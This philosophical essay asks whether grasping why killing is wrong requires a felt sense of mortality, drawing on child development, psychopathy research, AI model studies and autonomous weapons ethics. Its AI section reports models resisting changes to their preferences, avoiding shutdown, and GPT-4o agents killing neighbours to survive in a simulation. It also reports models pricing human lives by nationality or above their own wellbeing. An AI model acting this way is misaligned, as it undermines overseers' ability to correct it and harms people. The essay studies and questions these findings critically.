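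Children also act on the distinction between moral and conventional rules. *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions* describes experiments in which three-year-olds protested when a puppet tried to opt out of a moral rule, but not when it tried to opt out of a conventional one. They seem to expect even a puppet to understand that it cannot opt out of a moral rule as it could opt out of a game of chess.

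The ages may not be the same everywhere. *Emotion regulation and moral and social rule awareness in early childhood*, a study of Turkish preschoolers, warns that psychologists developed and validated this way of dividing rules mainly in Western countries.

### When children understand death

Understanding death involves several beliefs, which children may not acquire at the same time. *How to Tell If Animals Can Understand Death* takes a list of seven from the psychologist Virginia Slaughter. A child who has the full concept knows that the dead can no longer do or feel anything, that they cannot come back, that all living things die, that she herself will die, that death is inevitable, that it happens because the body breaks down, and that nobody can know exactly when it will come.

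Mark Speece and Sandor Brent reviewed the earlier research in 1984 and concluded that most children understand the main facts about death between the ages of five and seven. A newer study, *Research on the development of the concept of death in children*, used five questions to test whether five- and six-year-olds knew that death is irreversible. About 68% had a fully mature understanding and 30% an immature one. Some of the children with an immature understanding thought that a spell or medicine would bring a dead person back.

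Researchers do not always ask children about their own deaths. *A New Instrument to Assess Children’s Understanding of Death*, which presents a Spanish questionnaire, names four core components of the concept but does not separately list knowledge of one's own mortality. A child might therefore know that all living things die and still feel, like Ivan Ilyich, that this is true only of other people. None of the seven beliefs is a feeling, so these studies cannot show when children develop the felt sense of mortality that the 2020 argument requires.

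Children make their first moral judgements too early to fit the prediction. They separate moral rules from conventions at about three and learn the main facts about death two to four years later. According to the 2020 paper, they do not feel their own mortality until much later.

Understanding why killing is wrong, unlike understanding why hitting is wrong, probably does require some grasp of death. A three-year-old who thinks that medicine can wake the dead cannot fully understand what is wrong with killing, because she thinks it can be undone. She needs to learn that death is permanent, but she could learn that without learning that she will die too. A researcher could test this by finding children who know that death is permanent but think that they themselves will never die, and asking them why killing is wrong. If such a child answered that the dead man can never go home to his family,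 her belief in her own immortality would not seem to have kept her from understanding why killing is wrong.

### Whether a three-year-old understands

A defender of the 2020 argument can reply that children who make early moral judgements do not yet have a mature understanding of morality. The paper's example of immaturity, a boy who obeys only out of fear, does not fit these children, since they say that hitting is wrong even when a teacher allows it. But a child might know that a moral rule applies to everyone and still have little idea how much is at stake when somebody breaks it.

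Moral reasoning continues to develop. *Moral Reasoning about Aggressive Behavior* describes a Californian study of children aged six, eight and ten, in which the younger children appealed to authority more often in their reasons. In an Australian study, six- and seven-year-olds were asked about rejecting an aggressive child. Over a year, they became less willing to do so and gave more reasons that showed empathy. These changes happen while children are learning about death, which fits the defender's view. But children are also making closer friends, learning to read and getting better at explaining themselves in those years, so the timing does not show that learning about death causes the changes.

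The reply also weakens part of the defender's case. Skerker and colleagues argue that a weapon cannot tell moral rules from the rules of a game because it does not appreciate the value of life. If three-year-olds can draw the distinction before they appreciate the value of life, then drawing it does not require that appreciation, and a machine might be able to draw it too.

### Offenders who know the rules

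Psychopathy is a cluster of traits that includes a lack of empathy and guilt, superficial charm and poor impulse control. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave the children's test to a small sample of adult offenders. He expected that people untroubled by others' distress would fail to see what sets moral rules apart, and the psychopaths in his sample did not reliably separate the two kinds of rule.

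However, these men failed by treating conventions as if no authority could waive them. This was unexpected, because someone blind to morality should treat the rule against hitting as a convention. Blair suggested that the men were trying to look reformed in the hope of early release. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, points out that their answers might equally mean that psychopaths regard all rules as moral.

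In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs* (2012), Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tried to remove the incentive to show off by telling offenders that half the misdeeds on a list were wrong whatever the rules said, and asking them to pick out which. Among 109 offenders, the total psychopathy score did not predict how well they did. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

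Levy objects that the new instructions changed the question. Blair had asked offenders what they themselves thought, whereas Aharoni and colleagues in effect asked what most people think. An anthropologist can learn which rules a village treats as sacred without believing that they are sacred. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in test scores, as one would expect if the offenders were working out how other people use moral words. Offenders with the emotional traits of psychopathy also did somewhat worse on the test, although the total psychopathy score made no difference to performance.

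A Dutch experiment reported in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) used dilemmas instead of lists. It compared 14 psychopathic offenders with 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. Each man read 21 dilemmas and said whether he would do what was described. In one kind of case, people are hiding from enemy soldiers who will kill them all if they hear a noise, and a baby starts to cry. All three groups were more willing to cause a death from a distance, for instance by flipping a switch, than with their own hands, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. But in a separate stress test, levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other men and not in the psychopaths.

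Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths understand right and wrong but do not care. Fourteen psychopaths are too few to show that no difference in judgment exists. On four of the dilemmas in which a death would benefit others, the psychopaths said yes 20 to 40 percentage points more often than the other men. A yes-or-no answer is also much weaker evidence of understanding than Hills's six abilities. A man could give the same answer as everyone else about the baby without being able to explain why the choice is terrible.

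A larger body of data supports the same conclusion, though. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass*, pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual decisions in dilemmas and at 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning. The first correlation explains less than 3% of the variation in those decisions. The researchers found "at best modest support" for the view that psychopaths don't understand moral principles. Even the 0.16 needs careful interpretation, because they counted a willingness to sacrifice one person to save several as unusual, and some philosophers would make that choice on principle.

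### Not understanding or not caring

These results fit the view that psychopaths lack motivation better than the view that they lack knowledge. *Rational, emotional, or both* cites further evidence for this: people high in psychopathy are more likely to say they would sacrifice someone in a dilemma, but not more likely to judge it right. But both explanations may be partly true. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study that asked some participants whether they found an action acceptable, and others whether society would. Its results suggest that psychopathy is associated with differences in both people's own judgments and their beliefs about society's.

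The tests may also measure the wrong kind of understanding. According to *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, standard dilemmas test abstract principles, not judgements about causing a victim distress. Levy quotes a rapist who knew that his victims were frightened but did not see what was so bad about it: "I've been scared myself, and it wasn't unpleasant." Skerker and colleagues think people project their own feelings onto others. This man did so and was misled, because his own fear had not felt bad. He seems to have lacked understanding as well as concern. But he lacked an unpleasant experience of fear to draw on, which is closer to what Véliz requires than to a sense of mortality.

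Another of Levy's arguments, which is closer to the 2020 paper, concerns "mental time travel", the ability to relive one's past and imagine one's future from the inside. People need this ability to pursue a long plan, because they have to see what they do today as part of something that may take years. Many psychopaths seem poor at it. One prisoner told interviewers that he meant to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, though he was qualified for none of these. Levy thinks that someone with so little sense of his own future can hardly grasp that other people have plans, and so cannot grasp what killing a person takes away. One murderer spoke as if his victim still had a future, saying that the man had "learned a hard lesson about life".

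This is the best support from research on psychopathy for the claim about projects, but it is indirect. Levy admits that successful psychopaths, whom other writers call "snakes in suits", plan well. If they are as callous as other psychopaths, being able to carry out projects does not teach a person what other people's projects are worth. People with severe amnesia may also be unable to picture their own past or future, and they do not usually become callous, although most had years of ordinary life before they fell ill. The murderer's remark may also have been bravado or an excuse.

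These findings do not isolate the effect of mortality from that of other factors. Psychopaths are mortal and know that they are. A defender of the view that mortality matters could suggest that they do not feel this, since they seem to feel so little fear, but these experiments were not designed to measure how the men felt about dying.

### Autism and the concern to do right

The philosopher Jeanette Kennett compared psychopathy with autism in "Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency" (2002). Many autistic people find it hard to tell what others are thinking or feeling, yet many care a great deal about treating people properly. Suppose an autistic woman does not notice that her friend has been crying. When the friend tells her, she cancels her evening and stays, because she believes a friend should. Kennett thought that such people reach moral concern by taking reasons seriously, much as Kant described,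 and that psychopaths fail morally more because they lack this respect for reasons than because they lack empathy.

If Kennett is right, people can develop moral concern without the imaginative step on which Skerker and colleagues rely. But if autistic people share other people's feelings and only have trouble reading them, as Aaltola thinks, the woman's concern may rest on shared feeling after all. She also has feelings and plans of her own and knows that she will die, so her example is evidence against the need for one kind of empathy, but not against the need for mortality.

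### Judges who thought about their own deaths

If a sense of mortality helps people appreciate life, making them think about death might change how they treat others. In 1989 Abram Rosenblatt and colleagues published an experiment with American municipal court judges. Some judges answered questions about their own death, and then all set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Those who had thought about death set it far higher.

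The researchers were testing terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon had developed from the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker. According to the theory, people would live in terror if they kept their own death in mind. They protect themselves by believing in their culture's values and trying to live up to them, which lets them feel part of something that will outlast them. A reminder of death should therefore make them cling to those values and punish anyone who violates them. In a second experiment, with students, thinking about death made only those who already disapproved of prostitution more severe, which fits this explanation.

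Skerker and colleagues would hope for a different effect. The woman had endangered nobody's life, and being reminded of their own deaths did not make the judges treat her more gently. A defender can answer that the theory describes people pushing the thought of death away, whereas moral maturity means accepting it. Answering a few questions on a form is also a poor substitute for losing one's grandparents. Both points are reasonable, but they mean that the judges' behavior cannot support the 2020 argument either.

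The effect is in doubt. In Many Labs 4, a project organised by the psychologist Richard Klein, teams in many American laboratories repeated a related experiment from 1994, in which people who had thought about death became fonder of a writer who praised the United States and less fond of one who criticised it. The teams found little or no effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised them. Some supporters of the theory replied that the effect appeared when they excluded laboratories with too few participants, but other researchers disputed their analysis. The project did not repeat the experiment with the judges, but its results are a reason not to rely heavily on that experiment.

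### People who nearly died

Coming close to death is a much stronger reminder of mortality than filling in a questionnaire. In 2001 the Dutch cardiologist Pim van Lommel and colleagues published a study of people resuscitated after cardiac arrest. Some remembered a near-death experience, such as moving through a tunnel or meeting dead relatives. In later interviews, these patients were more likely than the others to say they had become more loving and accepting of other people.

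This difference does not show that people learn the value of life by facing its end, because the patients in both groups had nearly died. Those who remembered the experience said they had become more concerned for others, but they also tended to become less afraid of death and more convinced of an afterlife, so their concern grew as death came to seem less final to them. They were also adults who had presumably known for decades that killing was wrong, so they may have gained warmth or attention rather than a new understanding.

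Even a perfect result would show only how people come to understand killing, not what every agent needs in order to understand it. Nobody can study a child who will never die, so the closest substitute is a child who has not yet felt that she will. If one such child clearly understood why killing is wrong, a felt sense of mortality would not be necessary for that understanding. Studying adults who have both the feeling and the understanding cannot settle whether the feeling is necessary, however many are studied.

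## What studies of present AI systems show

AI systems do not grow old, and engineers can copy them. Studying a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, might therefore show whether an agent can understand the value of life without being mortal, which psychologists cannot test in humans. If a model failed to understand, its lack of mortality might not be the reason, because it has also had no childhood and may lack feelings. A success would be more informative, because it would prove that an agent can understand why killing is wrong without whatever the model lacks, but it is hard to tell whether a model has understood.

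### Long tasks and lasting commitments

Agents built on language models can now work on one task for a long time. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe how Anthropic's Mythos Preview found serious security flaws in every major operating system and web browser and wrote programs to exploit them. In almost every case, the only human guidance was an instruction to look for a flaw.

An AI agent can persist at a task, but somebody assigned it that task. A man who is building his own house still cares about it when he is at work, and may turn down a job in another city because of it. To find a similar commitment in an AI agent, a researcher would have to look for an aim that lasted from one task to the next and affected how the agent did them.

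Stable preferences might be a sign of such an aim. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, using pairs drawn from a list of 500. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. The largest models' answers were mostly consistent, and these models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. More than 60% of the time, the largest models named the outcome that their earlier choices had ranked highest.

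Larger models also tended to disfavour futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. This resembles the earlier suggestion that an agent which recognised the authority of morality would object to an engineer's plan to make it care less about killing. But Mazeika and colleagues tested preferences of every kind, so a model might disfavour losing a preference unrelated to morality just as much. They also say their results do not show models actively resisting such changes.

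In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether preferences of this kind motivate models to work harder. They first ranked outcomes by how strongly each of seven models preferred them, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes included government policies and lives saved among people of a given religion or nationality, or among animals of a given species. The rankings predicted about 94% of the choices held back for testing.

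Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that if the piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of three language models compared the pieces without knowing what the sponsor had promised. The researchers also tried other changes to the prompt:

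| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the panel preferred the work from the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Promised an outcome the model ranked high | Promised an outcome the model ranked low | 51.2% |
| Urged the model to do well | Did not urge it | 76.8% |
| Called the model "world-class" | Called it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promised a harmful outcome | Promised nothing | 40.5% |

The models could evidently do better work when urged, but the chance to bring about an outcome they preferred made no clear difference. They might work equally carefully whoever benefits, as a good translator might, or they might not have believed in the sponsor. Quality did fall when the promised outcome was harmful, so the models were not simply ignoring the promises, although the drop may only reflect training not to help with harmful causes.

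Skerker and colleagues would expect this result, since a preference that makes no difference to an agent's efforts has none of the importance of a personal project. Semler could accept it too, because preferences that produce little except answers to questions hardly count as desires under the theory Semler relies on. The result does not count against the claim that a future machine could have desires without feeling anything.

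### What the end of an AI system would be

Before asking whether an AI system has a sense of its own end, one has to decide what its end would be. A model consists of weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how it responds. A company usually runs many instances of a model at once, all using the same weights. A conversation adds the text that a user and one or more instances have exchanged. Each of these can come to an end, but copying makes it hard to say which end would be like a death:

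| Possible end | What stops | How copying complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation closes | One exchange | Someone can reload the saved text a year later, or two people can continue it in different directions |
| An instance stops | One running process | Other instances continue, and engineers can restart this one if they saved its state |
| Someone deletes the weights | The ability to run the model | Any surviving copy undoes the deletion, and many people may have downloaded an open model such as Llama |

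Some agents may keep notes between conversations. If someone erased ten years of an agent's notes but kept its weights, the agent could still talk and plan but would have lost its history. Losing the notes seems closer to severe amnesia than to death.

In *Synthesizing Methuselah*, Gibson (2023) considers a conscious machine that would be immortal only in Fischer's "medical" sense. It might run indefinitely if people replaced its worn parts, but an accident or a power failure could still end it. Gibson thinks the machine would remain the same individual on new hardware as long as its code stayed intact. But if engineers ran the same code on two computers at once, each copy would have an equal claim to be the original.

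Gibson also considers machines designed to shut down irreversibly, for example on a set date or after a set number of tasks. Such a machine would be mortal if no copies of it existed, and its designers could tell it so. Skerker and colleagues would still ask whether it felt that it was going to end, because a date in its code would not give it that feeling.

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and to interviewing models before retiring them. The constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 encourages them to work out what memory and continuity mean for an entity like themselves, without assuming that their case mirrors a human one. A Claude model might therefore be right not to think of retirement as death, which would make it harder to say what a sense of its own mortality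 should be about.

### Why a model's own account is weak evidence

If a researcher asks a language model whether it fears its end, the answer is hard to interpret. Models learn from diaries, novels and letters in which people write about dying, so a model could produce a moving account of dread whether or not it felt any. Developers also train models in how to talk about themselves, so a calm denial would be equally hard to interpret. A human diary is better evidence because its writer did not learn to write about fear only by predicting other people's diaries.

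Behaviour is not much easier to interpret. In some tests, models have acted to avoid being shut down. They may have done so because shutdown would have prevented them from finishing a task, or because they were imitating characters who fight for their lives.

### Agents that run out of energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents built on eight language models in a simulated world of 30 by 30 squares. An agent used two units of energy to move and one to stay put, and gained 50 by reaching a food source. It could also share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The researchers did not instruct the agents to survive, but they told each one that if its energy fell below zero, "you die and are removed from the world".

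In one experiment, two agents stood side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. The researchers then repeated it with one extra sentence, which told each agent that it was a player in a simulation game. The table shows how often the agents attacked or shared:

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared | Shared when told it was a game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
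| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |

Every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. GPT-4o's attacks would then have fallen from five to one. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in this experiment.

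In another experiment, the task was to fetch treasure from the north. GPT-4o always complied when the path was safe, but in only a third of trials when it had to cross a poison zone that the instructions described as deadly. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time, even when they had to cross the poison. GPT-4o's refusals do not necessarily show a survival instinct, since an agent that dies on the way cannot collect any treasure.

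Masumori and Ikegami interpret GPT-4o's response to the game sentence as a sign that its earlier attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. It could equally mean that the model continues whatever kind of story the instructions suggest. One agent wrote to its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive", which could come from an adventure novel. The researchers themselves trace the behaviour to training on human writing, which contains a lot of reasoning about survival. An agent's death also left the GPT-4o weights unchanged, and the model kept answering other people's questions.

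The agents could also remember only three steps, so they had hardly any history. Skerker and colleagues could say that such an agent avoids removal without any sense of what it would lose. If GPT-4o did have a survival instinct, that instinct led it to kill its neighbour. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which usually shared, is more encouraging for someone who thinks that reasoning is enough. But sharing could be imitation, just as attacking could, and the experiment did not test whether Haiku understood why its neighbour's existence mattered.

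### Putting a price on lives

Mazeika and colleagues also used their forced choices to estimate how models value different people's lives. They assume that the utility a model gives an outcome varies somewhat from one choice to the next. If outcome x has an average utility of μₓ and a spread of σₓ, the probability that the model picks x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the difference into a probability. If the averages are equal, the model picks x half the time. If the difference between them equals the denominator, it picks the better outcome about 84% of the time.

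The researchers then varied the number of lives saved in each country, N, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

The researchers compared utility curves to find how many lives from one country had the same utility to the model as a given number from another. GPT-4o's choices treated about ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life. They also ranked Pakistani lives above Chinese lives, and Chinese lives above American ones. GPT-4o placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

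The curve also implies that saving two lives instead of one adds as much utility as saving 2,000 instead of 1,000. Anyone who valued each life equally would think the second difference mattered 1,000 times as much. But the utilities are based on how reliably a model picks one outcome over another, so the curve may show only that models compare numbers by their ratio, as people do when they judge which of two bags is heavier.

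If the exchange rates are accurate, they support the doubt that Skerker and colleagues have about machines. GPT-4o would be treating lives as things to trade against each other, at rates that depend on nationality. Semler could reply that such rates show a failure of reasoning, since the model may also deny, when asked directly, that it prefers one country's people to another's. Mortality isn't an obvious remedy either, because many people who know they will die care more about some nationalities than others.

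### How the question changes the answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice had helped create the ranking. They asked GPT-4o to compare the lives of people from 11 countries, two countries at a time, on a scale with four options, each favouring one country in the pair. GPT-4o again preferred some countries to others. When they added a fifth option, "No preference", it chose that option for every pair.

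This result does not prove that the model values all lives equally. A hiring manager may sincerely say that she has no preference between two groups and still keep hiring from the same one. A slight tendency could explain why a model picks one Japanese life over one American life when forced to choose, but not why it would pick one Japanese life over nine American lives. Still, Khan and colleagues showed that the choice of scale can make the ranking appear or disappear, so the forced answers alone cannot establish that the ranking is a deep feature of the model.

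In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the situation in which models chose between outcomes. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Small 4, a Qwen3 model and two Llama models on 50 outcomes. The models faced the question either on its own or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video diary script. They ranked the outcomes in much the same order across situations, with an average correlation of 0.96. But for a typical pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across situations was 2.47 times the smallest, and the amount of money that a model treated as equal to a life nearly doubled from one situation to another.

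When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions tested. It did so for two regions when writing the video diary, and for none in the other three situations. It ordered the outcomes about human life in nearly the same way every time, so the change was mainly in how they ranked against other outcomes.

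A soldier who understood why he should spare a surrendering man would not change his mind because he was writing a school essay. Skerker and colleagues could therefore take the shifts as evidence that the models have only learned how different kinds of writing treat death. A defender of reasoning could agree that these models reason badly, but would point out that human judgements also depend on wording, even though humans are mortal and most presumably have projects. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people chose differently between the same two health programmes depending on whether the question mentioned lives saved or deaths.

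### Judging the reasoning instead of the choice

A model's explanation of a choice may reveal more about its understanding than the choice alone. *MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 moral dilemmas and 23,018 criteria for reasoning well about them. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy helped write the benchmark. In one dilemma, an AI research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending its reporting rules. Under the criteria, good reasoning should identify what matters, weigh it clearly and suggest something useful and harmless. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for something that would badly damage an answer, to +3, for something essential.

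The researchers used half of the dilemmas and graded the reasoning that models write before giving their answers, although developers of closed models often release only a summary of it. Another language model did the grading. The percentages show how many criteria each model met:

| Model | Identified what mattered | Weighed it logically | Avoided harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 55.9% | 51.5% | 84.6% |
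| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.8% | 43.3% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.1% | 26.9% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.1% | 65.1% | 83.9% |
| Average of 14 models | 52.7% | 47.9% | 81.1% |

The models were much better at avoiding harmful advice than at explaining how to balance one consideration against another. This could mean that training taught them which answers to avoid without teaching them why, but it could also be because a model can avoid bad advice by omitting it, whereas explaining a trade-off requires writing something. Missing many criteria also does not prove poor understanding, since essays that experts wrote as examples of good reasoning averaged only about 0.54 on the benchmark's weighted scale, on which 1 is perfect.

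A separate set of 150 dilemmas tested whether models could follow a particular moral theory. The models averaged 65.9% when told to reason as Kantians and 64.8% when told to reason as utilitarians, who judge acts by how much happiness they produce. A defender of reasoning can cite this result, since following a theory takes some of the abilities that Hills lists. But arguing from either theory on request does not show that a model recognises the authority of moral reasons, just as arguing for a client does not show what a barrister believes.

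Test questions may also help models by making the morally important facts obvious. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people who were not experts in ethics. According to MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence*, the models generally did better than the people on standard short cases, and GPT-4o scored higher on four of five measures. Kilov and colleagues then wrote new cases that hid the important facts among irrelevant details and avoided obviously moral language. On these, several models did worse than the people, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet became much worse at picking out what mattered.

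This could be what Véliz had in mind when she predicted that machines would sooner or later meet a case nobody had listed. Skerker and colleagues might add that an agent that cared about lives would notice a risk to one even if nobody used the word "kill". Semler treats noticing what matters as part of responding to moral reasons, so on that view the models failed a test of reasoning. Better models might pass it without feeling anything, but Kilov and colleagues' result shows why a high score on tidy examples is not enough.

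### Competence and performance

Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and others distinguish moral performance from moral competence in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, a 2026 proposal in *Nature*. A model performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers, but it is competent only if it gives them because of morally relevant considerations. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the researchers works, gives the example of a model that decides who receives an organ transplant. The model might choose the right patient because she is the sickest, or only because her file resembles files that doctors approved in the past.

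Haas and colleagues recommend both adversarial tests, designed to expose a lack of competence, and confirmatory tests, designed to find positive evidence of it. A tester might check that the transplant model's output stays the same when the patient's surname changes but responds to changes in her chance of surviving without the operation. The proposal also has to allow for moral pluralism, since people in different places may reasonably disagree about how much a patient's age should count.

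A similar test could examine whether a model grasps what is bad about death. Researchers could describe an imaginary country in which doctors can wake the dead the next morning, unharmed and with all their memories. A model that had only learned that killing is terrible might judge a killing there as it would anywhere else, while one that understood why killing is usually so serious would answer that the victim had been assaulted and had lost a night, but not the rest of his life. If the model could also explain what changes for the victim's family, and apply the same reasoning to a country where the dead wake after thirty years, it would seem to grasp the permanence of death better than a three-year-old who thinks that medicine can undo it.

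Semler could count this as evidence of moral understanding, provided the model worked out the answers instead of copying them from similar stories. Skerker and colleagues could reply that the model calculated the size of a loss that meant nothing to it. But they would then have to accept that a machine can understand what a person loses by dying, and explain what else it must understand to know why killing someone is wrong.

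## Whether the missing understanding matters when a machine kills

Many people think a rifleman who follows the laws of war does no wrong to an enemy soldier he shoots in battle. Skerker and colleagues claim that an officer does wrong the same soldier by sending an autonomous weapon to kill him, even if the weapon follows the same laws, because the weapon cannot understand the value of his life.

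### What soldiers permit

Skerker and colleagues start their argument with the police. They say that everyone has a duty to help protect other people's rights, and that just institutions are usually the best way to do this. They conclude that people give up their right not to be arrested by police who follow the rules, since the police could not otherwise protect anyone. Tourists give up the same right to the police of the country they are visiting, but no one gives it up to a private citizen, such as a neighbour.

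On this account, soldiers do something similar. Each army protects its own people, and it could not do so if enemy soldiers kept their full right not to be attacked. A man who enlists therefore gives up this right against enemy soldiers, and they give up theirs against him. He never says so. The claim is only that we can "model" him as agreeing, because the arrangement lets his own army do its job and protects him from needless suffering. The account leaves out conscripts, who need a more complicated argument. The volunteer keeps his right against everyone else, so an enemy civilian who shot him would wrong him.

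A permission leaves its holder free to act or hold back, so on this view only a duty-bearer can have one. If machines cannot be duty-bearers, soldiers cannot have given them permission to attack. An enemy officer also cannot pass his own permission on to a machine. Similarly, an accountant who may read a client's financial records may not send them to another firm, and a business executive cannot let his seven-year-old daughter negotiate for him. If the officer wounds a man with a rifle, the man has no good reason to resent him, but he does if the officer's robot wounds him.

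The authors see no such problem with a rifle or a long-range missile, because a human being still chooses the target. Similarly, the accountant in the example may use software to sort his client's payments and flag mistakes, and she has no complaint, because he is still doing her accounts. So the authors have to show that an autonomous weapon is more like the other firm than like the software.

### Agent or tool

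One objection is that an officer wrongs nobody by using an autonomous weapon, whether or not it can follow the moral rules of war. If it cannot, it is only a tool, and he kills with it as he would with a rifle. If it can, it must be able to weigh civilian lives against a military gain, so it is a moral agent and soldiers could give it permission.

The authors accept what the objection says about simple weapons. They answer the rest with their distinction between empirical mistakes (about the facts), practical mistakes (in carrying out a decision) and moral mistakes (in weighing known facts). A machine that never got tired might break the rules less often than soldiers do just by making fewer empirical and practical mistakes, so a good record would not prove that it was a moral agent.

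This answers the claim that a weapon that follows the rules must be a moral agent, but it does not show that the weapon is more than a tool. A guided missile also misses less often than a tired gunner, and the authors count it as a tool. They say that an autonomous weapon has an "intermediate" kind of agency, enough to choose a target but not enough to hold a permission. Such agency is possible, since a dog can choose whom to bite and has no duties. But a dog wants to bite, whereas the authors doubt that a weapon has beliefs or desires, and conclude that it cannot act for reasons at all. If so, it is hard to say how it chooses a target any more than a landmine does. A weapon with less of a mind is more clearly unable to hold a permission, but it is also more natural to say that the officer does the killing.

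The philosopher Michael Robillard, like Heller, denies that such weapons decide anything. Skerker and colleagues describe him as holding the designers who programmed a weapon's orders responsible for the deaths it causes. They reply that a soldier's agreement is with the people who use weapons, not with those who design them. Otherwise, soldiers could attack an elderly engineer because she had helped design an enemy aircraft thirty years earlier.

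That is a good reason not to treat designers as combatants, but the officer who launches the weapon is already a combatant. If the weapon only carries out orders, he is the obvious person to count as the attacker. He may not know whom it will kill, but neither does a soldier who throws a grenade into a dark cellar. The paper would have to show that a weapon can make decisions that are not its programmers' or the officer's. It calls whether machine learning could produce such decisions a complicated question and leaves it open.

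### Being able to act for moral reasons

In 2015, Purves and Jenkins objected that autonomous weapons cannot act for the right reasons. But such machines cannot act for the wrong reasons either, so if most soldiers killed out of hatred, the objection would be a reason to replace them with machines.

The 2020 paper avoids this by requiring only that the killer be able to act for moral reasons, whether or not he does. A soldier who hates his enemy and shoots him within the rules does not wrong him, because the soldier has that capacity. If a machine shoots the same man without malice, the officer who sent it wrongs him. Although this sounds odd, other permissions work the same way. A vote is valid even if the voter chose the candidate by tossing a coin, but a parrot cannot cast a valid vote even if it pecks the best name on the ballot.

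The comparison is less helpful when individuals within an army differ. The authors say that an enemy who sent an army of sociopathic killers against soldiers would wrong them, because such killers are not duty-bearers. Any large army probably has a few men who cannot care about anyone. Suppose one of them fires a gun in an ordinary artillery battery. On the authors' view, the soldiers his shells kill suffer a wrong that those killed by the next gun do not, although nobody on either side can tell the difference. The authors could accept this, but it is hard to believe that such a wrong explains people's horror at killer robots.

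### Respect for the enemy

Sparrow had earlier explained the wrong of killing by machine as a lack of respect. He drew on Thomas Nagel's idea that even in war one must treat an enemy as a person and not just as part of a situation. When a machine picks the target, Sparrow argued, in some sense nobody decides whether that person should live or die.

In *Robots and Respect*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) replied that accepted weapons are no different in this way. They added that if an army may send soldiers, and sending machines instead would kill fewer civilians, then sending the machines is compatible with respect. In a note, they said that recent progress had made worries about machine "understanding" moot. They wrote that a machine could outperform people whether or not it understood the significance of its choices, and their examples included AlphaGo, a program that had beaten a champion at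 the board game Go.

Four years later, they and Skerker made this missing understanding central to their argument. The two claims are compatible, since a machine might be better than a soldier at finding lawful targets and still have no permission to attack them. But the later paper changes the conclusion about respect, because if soldiers have given machines no permission, every person an autonomous weapon attacks is an illegitimate target, and choosing carefully among them does not make the attack respectful.

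Sparrow also argued that respect depends partly on what people take to be respectful. *Robot warfare* (Madock, 2024) explains that he treats the public's revulsion at autonomous weapons as a sign that using them is incompatible with respect. Mutilating a dead soldier dishonours him even though it causes him no pain. Skerker and colleagues object that weapons usually considered evil in themselves, such as poison gas, are cruel, whereas autonomous weapons need not be. Sparrow, in *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), doubts that cruelty distinguishes evil weapons from accepted ones, because accepted weapons also cause terrible suffering. He has a point, since a man with shell splinters in his stomach may die as slowly as a man who has breathed gas.

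However, customs change, and if people got used to robots in war, sending one might no longer be an insult, even though the robot would understand no more about life than before. This part of Sparrow's view therefore depends more on people's attitudes to the machine than on its understanding.

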